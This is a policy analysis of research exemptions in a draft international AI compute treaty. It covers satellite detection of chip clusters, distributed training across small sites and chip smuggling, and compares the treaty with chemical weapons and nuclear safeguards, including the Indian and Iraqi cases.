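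The conclusion is sound within its scope, but the analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or political obstacles. It is also limited to specialised AI chips, so it excludes older and general-purpose hardware, which is common in universities.

If monitoring turned out to be weak, a shutdown would protect the treaty and keep the world safe from those chips, but the university, in the research tier, would lose the use of a $2 million cluster without breaking any rule. Article VII sets no deadline for inspectors to find an acceptable method and offers the owner no compensation, so inspectors would have little reason to hurry. Negotiators could give them a reason by requiring the coalition to lend the university monitored chips elsewhere until its own were running again, though no draft proposes this.

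Barnett also describes shutdown as a last resort, because owners would lose the benefits of both running existing models and training new ones. A government that expected to switch off most of its chips might never sign the treaty.

### What satellites can and can't find

These methods work only on clusters that inspectors know about. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but they would still have to find those sold before the treaty began. Searching building by building would be slow because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, the world has tens of thousands of data centres and only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips.

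Epoch AI could place only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips in particular buildings, and it did not name an owner for about 4.5 million. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Little is known about chip smuggling into China, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there.

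Satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is visible. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones, including a university cluster that nobody had tried to hide.

The table shows what changes as a site gets smaller. The power and cooling details come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the training times are based on the MIRI drafters' assumptions about chip speed.

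| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling visible from above | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI cap) | Time to 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 320 years |

Satellite detection works well with a cap of 10^27 FLOP but not with one of 10^24. Any site too small for satellites to find would need more than three years to reach the higher cap, giving inspectors that long to learn of it by other means. A site at the limit of reliable detection could exceed the lower cap in little more than a day, and one a hundred times smaller could do so in four months. The higher cap's advantage would shrink if better methods allowed dangerous models to be trained with less computation.

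Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to visit. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a cluster of 100 chips. University campuses use a lot of electricity steadily, so the bill for a whole campus would reveal very little about one server room.

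Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. But the figure is for sites whose owners aren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed if a government set out to conceal it.

Scher and colleagues take much the same view of larger sites. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. They expect the search to become difficult below 100 chips. For the smallest clusters, they would rely on sales records, interviews, informers and offers to buy the chips.

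### Many small clusters together

A treaty that exempts small clusters also has to consider their number, because many of them could together exceed a cap that none could reach alone in a reasonable time. Fifty clusters of 16 chips have the combined speed of 800 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if they worked together as efficiently as one machine. They would be less efficient than that because ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, but researchers keep reducing this handicap.

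The MIRI draft already prohibited owners from linking clusters in this way, but in April 2026 MIRI acknowledged that inspectors might not be able to enforce the prohibition because each site would be below the registration limit. It responded with the amendment limiting unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 standard H100s. MIRI says this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across small sites and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites needed, and MIRI thinks it very unlikely that all the technicians would keep quiet.

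Those numbers come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and MIRI announced them before releasing the full study. They also apply to frontier models, whose training runs are at least a hundred times larger than the draft's cap. Someone going only slightly over 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites and helpers. The argument that a secret of this size can't be kept is therefore weakest for the smallest violations, though these are also the least dangerous.

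The amendment would affect some universities that have no interest in linking clusters. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A laboratory with two eight-chip H200 servers has 16 H100-equivalents of speed, which the original draft left unregistered, but its 2,256 gigabytes of memory would put it over the new limit. It would have to register, admit inspectors and perhaps send its servers to a monitored centre. The most H200s a laboratory could have without registering would be nine. MIRI does not discuss the burden on researchers in its announcement.

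### Universities as buyers of restricted chips

Export controls offer some evidence of how restricted chips reach research institutions. In January 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese tender documents showed universities and state research institutes buying small numbers of Nvidia chips after the United States banned their export to China. Tsinghua University had bought about 80 A100s, the model before the H100, since the 2022 ban. The Harbin Institute of Technology, already under US export restrictions, had bought six. The suppliers Reuters identified did not include Nvidia or its approved retailers.

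Reuters found more cases that April, in which ten Chinese organisations, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had obtained restricted chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. Some of the equipment may have been in stock before the rules tightened.

Tsinghua's 80 chips are together about as fast as 25 H100s. If they were all in one building, the MIRI draft would require them to be registered, though they would need about 15 months to reach its training cap. The reports trace where the chips went and contain no evidence that a university trained anything dangerous. There was also no international cap to break. The reports do show that small numbers of chips can get past a sales ban even when the buyer is a famous institution that does not hide its name.

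It is also reassuring that the journalists found the purchases in public documents. Universities that spend public money have to invite bids and record what they buy, so a treaty's inspectors could find most academic clusters by searching those records. The records would not help them find chips that a private buyer got from a smuggler or that a government bought for a secret project.

### How long the search stays feasible

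In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks how governments might lose the ability to do any of this. A fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, which makes it easier to track. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and governments that expect a treaty might stockpile chips before it begins. Some will also have chips in military sites they refuse to open, so even an honest government would struggle to prove it was hiding nothing.

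The number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. If governments tracked 99 percent of today's 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would still be missing, twenty times as many as satellites can reliably find in one place. That 1 percent will grow in number as factories produce more chips. Barnett rates a failure to track existing chips as difficult to reverse, and their widespread distribution as perhaps impossible to reverse in practice.

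Barnett doesn't predict when this will happen. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how capable the next model will be, so governments might realize only afterward that they had waited too long. That is a reason to begin early, but the argument is hard to test because it is unclear what evidence would show that there was still time to wait.

Inspectors' task would become much larger if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors would have to know what small clusters were running as well as what they were training. Two servers in a university basement, too slow to be a concern under any current draft, could be enough to run a stolen copy.

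Barnett recommends several steps governments could take before any treaty exists. New chips could report their location and stop working if someone disabled that function. Governments could also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres instead. Such limits would affect universities long before a cap did. A department that rented chips could train the same models as before if it could afford the rental and its data could leave the campus. However, it would no longer have its own machine, and an outside company would keep the records of its use.

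## What research exemptions in nuclear and chemical treaties have shown

Chemists and nuclear physicists have worked for decades under treaties that restrict what they may keep in a laboratory. Al Ramiah and colleagues name two of these regimes as models for the chip controls they propose: the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the inspections that support the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The chemical treaty lets small laboratories work without telling anyone, while the nuclear regime gives research very little special treatment. The nuclear regime also has a longer record of failures.

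### Grams, kilograms and one tonne

The convention sets its tightest limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas and the poison ricin. A country may make them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and only in amounts those purposes justify. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the limits.

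A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare anything or admit inspectors. A facility that makes more than that, up to 10 kilograms a year, needs its government's approval. The government must send a technical description at least 180 days before a new facility starts work, and then report each year what the facility made and what it expects to make next. Inspectors check on site that the facility makes only the declared chemicals, in amounts that fit the stated purpose, and that nobody diverts them.

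Any larger production must take place at one "single small-scale facility" per country. Each reaction vessel there may hold no more than 100 litres, and all the vessels above five litres may together hold no more than 500 litres. Across all its laboratories, a country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

| Chemical Weapons Convention | Conditions | Nearest step in the MIRI draft |
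|---|---|---|
| under 100 g a year at one laboratory | none, if the work is research or medicine | free training, up to 10^22 FLOP |
| 100 g to 10 kg a year at one facility | national approval, yearly declarations, inspection | monitored band, up to 10^24 FLOP |
| one small-scale facility per country | inspection, limits on equipment | carve-outs above the cap |
| over one tonne in a country | banned | all other training above 10^24 FLOP |

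In both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the MIRI draft treaty, the upper limit of the monitored tier is a hundred times the lower limit. But the convention counts a year's production, so a chemist can't avoid the 100-gram limit by working in small batches. The MIRI draft sets no yearly total for training runs below its monitored tier.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government approves a facility once, and its scientists then plan their own experiments within the declared limits. MIRI's draft AI treaty would be stricter, requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run. An AI treaty could copy the convention's approach by giving a university a yearly allowance of computing operations at a declared facility, but inspectors would need a way to measure the total.

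The national ceiling also limits what many small laboratories can do together. Reaching one tonne would take 10,000 laboratories making almost 100 grams each. The MIRI draft has no national ceiling for free training, so the number of small clusters in a country could grow without limit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives defensive research less freedom than other research. A laboratory that makes even one gram of a nerve agent to test gas masks can't use the 100-gram exemption and must do the work at an approved facility. The negotiators had good reason, since people who study protection against a weapon often need to make it. The MIRI draft instead lists safety evaluations among its possible exemptions, though some of them test how dangerous a model can be.

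The rules also had to be amended for ordinary medicine. Governments must give 30 days' notice before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad. One of these chemicals, saxitoxin, is also used in tests for shellfish poisoning, where a month's delay could matter. A paragraph added later lets governments send up to five milligrams for medical diagnosis with same-day notice. An AI treaty would probably need similar changes, which is a reason to make its research rules easy to amend.

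### What the gram limits do not prevent

About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams is around 10,000 lethal doses. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted that risk because an army needs tonnes. Their exemption keeps permitted research far below military scale, but it can't prevent someone from using the agent to commit murder.

In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned the use of Novichoks as weapons, but they were not on Schedule 1, so the Schedule 1 limits on quantity did not apply to them. Member states added them in a change that took effect in June 2020. An AI treaty that listed approved or restricted methods would face the same delay whenever someone invented a new method.

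Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons sites. In 2015, diplomats told Reuters that inspectors had found traces of sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had not declared any such work. The government had made an incomplete declaration, which a different gram limit would not have prevented.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a university abusing the 100-gram exemption to supply a weapons programme. That is mildly reassuring, but exempt laboratories file no declarations, so the treaty's own records would not reveal such a case.

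### How inspectors treat a research reactor

A research reactor produces neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, but it can also turn uranium into plutonium for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects these reactors to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the IAEA's standard terms for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

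Under these terms, a research reactor counts as a facility, as a power station does. The government must describe the reactor's design before nuclear material arrives, keep accounts of every batch, and report changes in the stock within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur. Inspectors measure the material themselves and can use seals and surveillance equipment.

The number of inspections depends on the material at the site, measured in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Five kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is suitable for a bomb, comes to 4.3 effective kilograms. A reactor with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. Reactors with more can get up to 50 inspector-days a year on average.

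Scientists have more protection under the nuclear and chemical treaties than they would under the MIRI draft. Inspectors may not operate equipment or order staff to carry out an experiment. They can examine sensitive designs at the site, so no copy has to leave the country. A government can also reject an individual inspector. A treaty that required inspectors to read unpublished code could adopt all three rules.

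Small quantities of nuclear material can be exempt from inspection only if the government asks, and the limits apply to the country as a whole. A country may exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined and up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. If anyone stores or processes exempt material together with inspected material, the agreement must provide for inspection of the exempt material to resume. The MIRI draft's ban on dividing a cluster to avoid registration has a similar purpose.

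Earlier rules also exempted small reactors. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1960s safeguards system, which exempted plutonium from any reactor that made no more than 100 grams a year. At that rate, a reactor would need 80 years to make the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The MIRI drafters leave 16 chips unregistered for the same reason. The 1972 terms have no such exemption.

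Critics think the IAEA's figure for the plutonium needed to make a bomb is much too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut it by a factor of about eight, to one kilogram. If the critics are right, the amount that a country may exempt as harmless would be enough for a bomb.

### India's CIRUS reactor

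Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor, which began operating in 1960, and the United States supplied its heavy water. The reactor was not under IAEA safeguards, which did not exist at the time of the sale, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. India instead promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

In 1974, India removed fuel rods from the CIRUS reactor, extracted their plutonium and used it in its first nuclear test (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). India called the test a peaceful explosion and only later acknowledged that it had tested a weapon design. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor running until 2010.

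The promise failed partly because the two sides had not agreed on what it meant. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes the Canadian agreement's safeguards as minimal and notes that India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. A research exemption that depends on a government's account of its own purpose would have the same weakness, especially if the treaty left words such as "scientific" or "safety" undefined.

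Dawn puts CIRUS's output at 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year or more, at least 66 times the limit for small reactors in the IAEA's later rules, so a size exemption was not to blame. If those rules had applied to CIRUS, inspectors could have counted its fuel rods and reported any that India removed, but they could not have stopped India from removing them.

### Iraq's inspected reactors

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its research reactors were under IAEA safeguards. At the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, inspectors visited the declared facilities twice a year. Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that those facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site.

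Iraq did some of its secret work inside an inspected reactor. A United Nations report on the 1991 inspections describes a plan to make several kilograms of uranium oxide, irradiate it in the IRT-5000 reactor and extract a few grams of plutonium. Inspectors had been accounting for the fuel Iraq declared, but Iraq put undeclared uranium into the reactor between their visits. The closest equivalent in AI would be a secret training run on registered chips.

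Inspectors eventually removed six grams of plutonium from Iraq. IAEA board records from 1991 show that Germany's representative complained that Iraq had dismissed three grams as insignificant. Three grams is far too little for a bomb, and a government may ask to exempt up to one kilogram. But Iraq had not asked for an exemption, and separating even a few grams gave its chemists practice. Leakage from small AI experiments raises the same problem.

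Iraq also planned to use its reactor fuel directly. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, describes an August 1990 order, given just after the invasion of Kuwait, to build a bomb from the inspected fuel within six months. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* adds that the Iraqis intended to wait until after the inspectors' routine November visit and to have the uranium in metal form by April 1991. Inspectors visited twice a year, so the next visit was probably due around May.

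Inspectors knew about Iraq's fuel and had counted it correctly, so the weak point was timing. Allied bombing stopped work on the device in January 1991, when it was already several months behind schedule. Albright thinks a device was unlikely before that summer, so an inspection in May might still have exposed the plan in time. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have less time, because a registered cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's compute cap in 12 days.

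The size of the reactor would have been a poor guide to this risk. One of the two reactors, Tammuz-2, which Iraq had bought from France, had a power of only 0.8 megawatts, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Its highly enriched fuel made it dangerous. A small computing cluster would likewise be dangerous if it held a copy of a very capable model.

### A secret programme that inspectors missed

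Iraq ran its largest weapons effort away from the inspected reactors. Its engineers tried at least five ways of enriching uranium, at a cost of more than $1 billion, Albright estimates. Their most advanced method used huge magnets at a site called Tarmiya. Iraq had also failed to report nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, 40 times the amount it could have asked to exempt.

Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the number of people involved at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Newspapers had speculated about Iraq for years, but Thorne writes that the IAEA had no hard information. This weakens the argument that secret AI training on many small sites would soon come to light because so many technicians would know about it. A dictatorship can keep thousands of people quiet, at least when inspectors have no right to go and look. A whistleblower programme would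 probably work better in a country where people can safely speak to outsiders.

The inspectors who arrived after the war had intelligence photographs and the right to go anywhere. They noticed that the Tarmiya site, which Iraq had described as a transformer factory, had needed far more electricity than such a factory would. They later climbed a water tower at a military camp and saw a convoy carrying the magnets out of the back gate.

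An earlier attempt to enforce the rules by bombing may have made the secrecy worse. In June 1981, Israel destroyed Osirak, a larger French-built research reactor that had not yet begun operating, because it believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. The head of Iraq's enrichment programme later told inspectors that the programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. He may have had reasons to blame Israel, and Albright notes that Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment. But Iraq formally chose the enrichment route later in 1981, which fits his account. AI proposals that rely on missiles as a last resort should allow for the possibility that a strike on a declared laboratory would lead its government to continue the work in secret.

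### Inspection beyond the declared sites

The discoveries in Iraq were the main reason governments agreed on a new model protocol in 1997. Under the 1972 terms, inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed "strategic points". The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the government first and usually needed its agreement.

The protocol lets inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also sample air, soil or dust at other locations for traces of secret work. If a government can't provide access to one of those locations, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. These powers would have opened the rest of Tuwaitha to inspectors and made Tarmiya harder to hide, but they apply only in countries that accept the protocol.

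The protocol also tightened the exemption for small quantities. Governments must now report how much exempt material they have, where it is and what it is for, although they don't need to keep detailed accounts of it. An AI treaty could adopt this compromise for clusters below its registration limit. A laboratory with 16 chips would file a short yearly statement but would not face regular inspections, and investigators could compare the statement with sales records.

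Governments must declare research on reactors, enrichment and other parts of the fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material. But the protocol gives scientists one large exemption by leaving "theoretical or basic scientific research" out of its definition, along with medical and agricultural uses. It also doesn't restrict what physicists may teach or publish. The MIRI draft's limits on AI methods go much further, so nuclear inspections aren't a precedent for them.

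Iraq's experience gives some support to the drafters' worry about open research. Its scientists chose magnetic enrichment partly because published work described it so well, much of it declassified by the United States after the Second World War. About 20 Iraqis also trained at a German company in 1989, where they secretly copied the layout of pipes for a uranium enrichment plant. But by 1990 Iraq had made only about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium with the magnetic method. Knowledge helped, but building reliable machines took many years. A better training algorithm can spread faster, because anyone with suitable chips can run it.

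### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear inspectors rely on a simple subtraction:

material unaccounted for = amount in the records − amount that inspectors measure

If a reactor's records show 10 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 9.9, someone must explain the missing 100 grams or show that the difference is within measurement error. Inspectors can't detect a secret training run this way, because the cluster has the same number of chips before and after, and the computation leaves no material to measure. They could instead use methods such as sensors, power readings and reruns of computations, but so far these have worked mainly in small tests.

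Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself, because output in both cases depends on the number of machines and how long they run. Iraq, for example, planned to make 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year with 1,000 centrifuges. But inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a centrifuge, while a training run takes in data and electricity, and they can meter only the electricity without seeing the owner's files.

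The same chip can train a harmless model or a forbidden one, which is another objection to a research tier. Research reactors posed a similar problem, since CIRUS produced plutonium in the same way that it produced neutrons for research. Nuclear engineers reduced the problem by changing the fuel. Since 1978, the United States has helped research reactors in many countries switch to uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which is unsuitable for a practical bomb. Most experiments can continue with the new fuel. If Iraq's reactors had used it, the 1990 plan would have required a working enrichment plant. Limits on chips' number formats or connections are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they would do little for a university whose permitted work is training models.

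A more serious difference is that models can be copied. Someone who steals a kilogram of plutonium has only that kilogram and leaves a gap in the stock, while someone who steals a model leaves the original in place and can make any number of copies. Inspectors could fly Iraq's plutonium out of the country and destroy its magnets, but nobody could be sure of deleting every copy of a model. An AI treaty therefore has to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes, whereas nuclear inspectors may still have time to recover stolen material.

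The danger threshold also moves much faster in AI. The laws of physics fix how much plutonium can sustain a chain reaction, yet people still argue over whether a threshold for bomb material should be lowered by a factor of eight. If the computation needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year, it falls eightfold in less than two years.

The best reply to these objections is that chips may be easier to control at the source than nuclear technology was. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can track new chips because so few companies make them. Iraq, by contrast, imported uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and produced more as a by-product of making fertiliser. The main equipment for its magnets was not on international export control lists.

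Chip suppliers can refuse a sale or report who bought the chips and where they went, but reporting would not limit what the buyer does with them. Canada knew where India's CIRUS research reactor was for the 14 years before India's 1974 nuclear test, and India still used plutonium from the reactor in that test.
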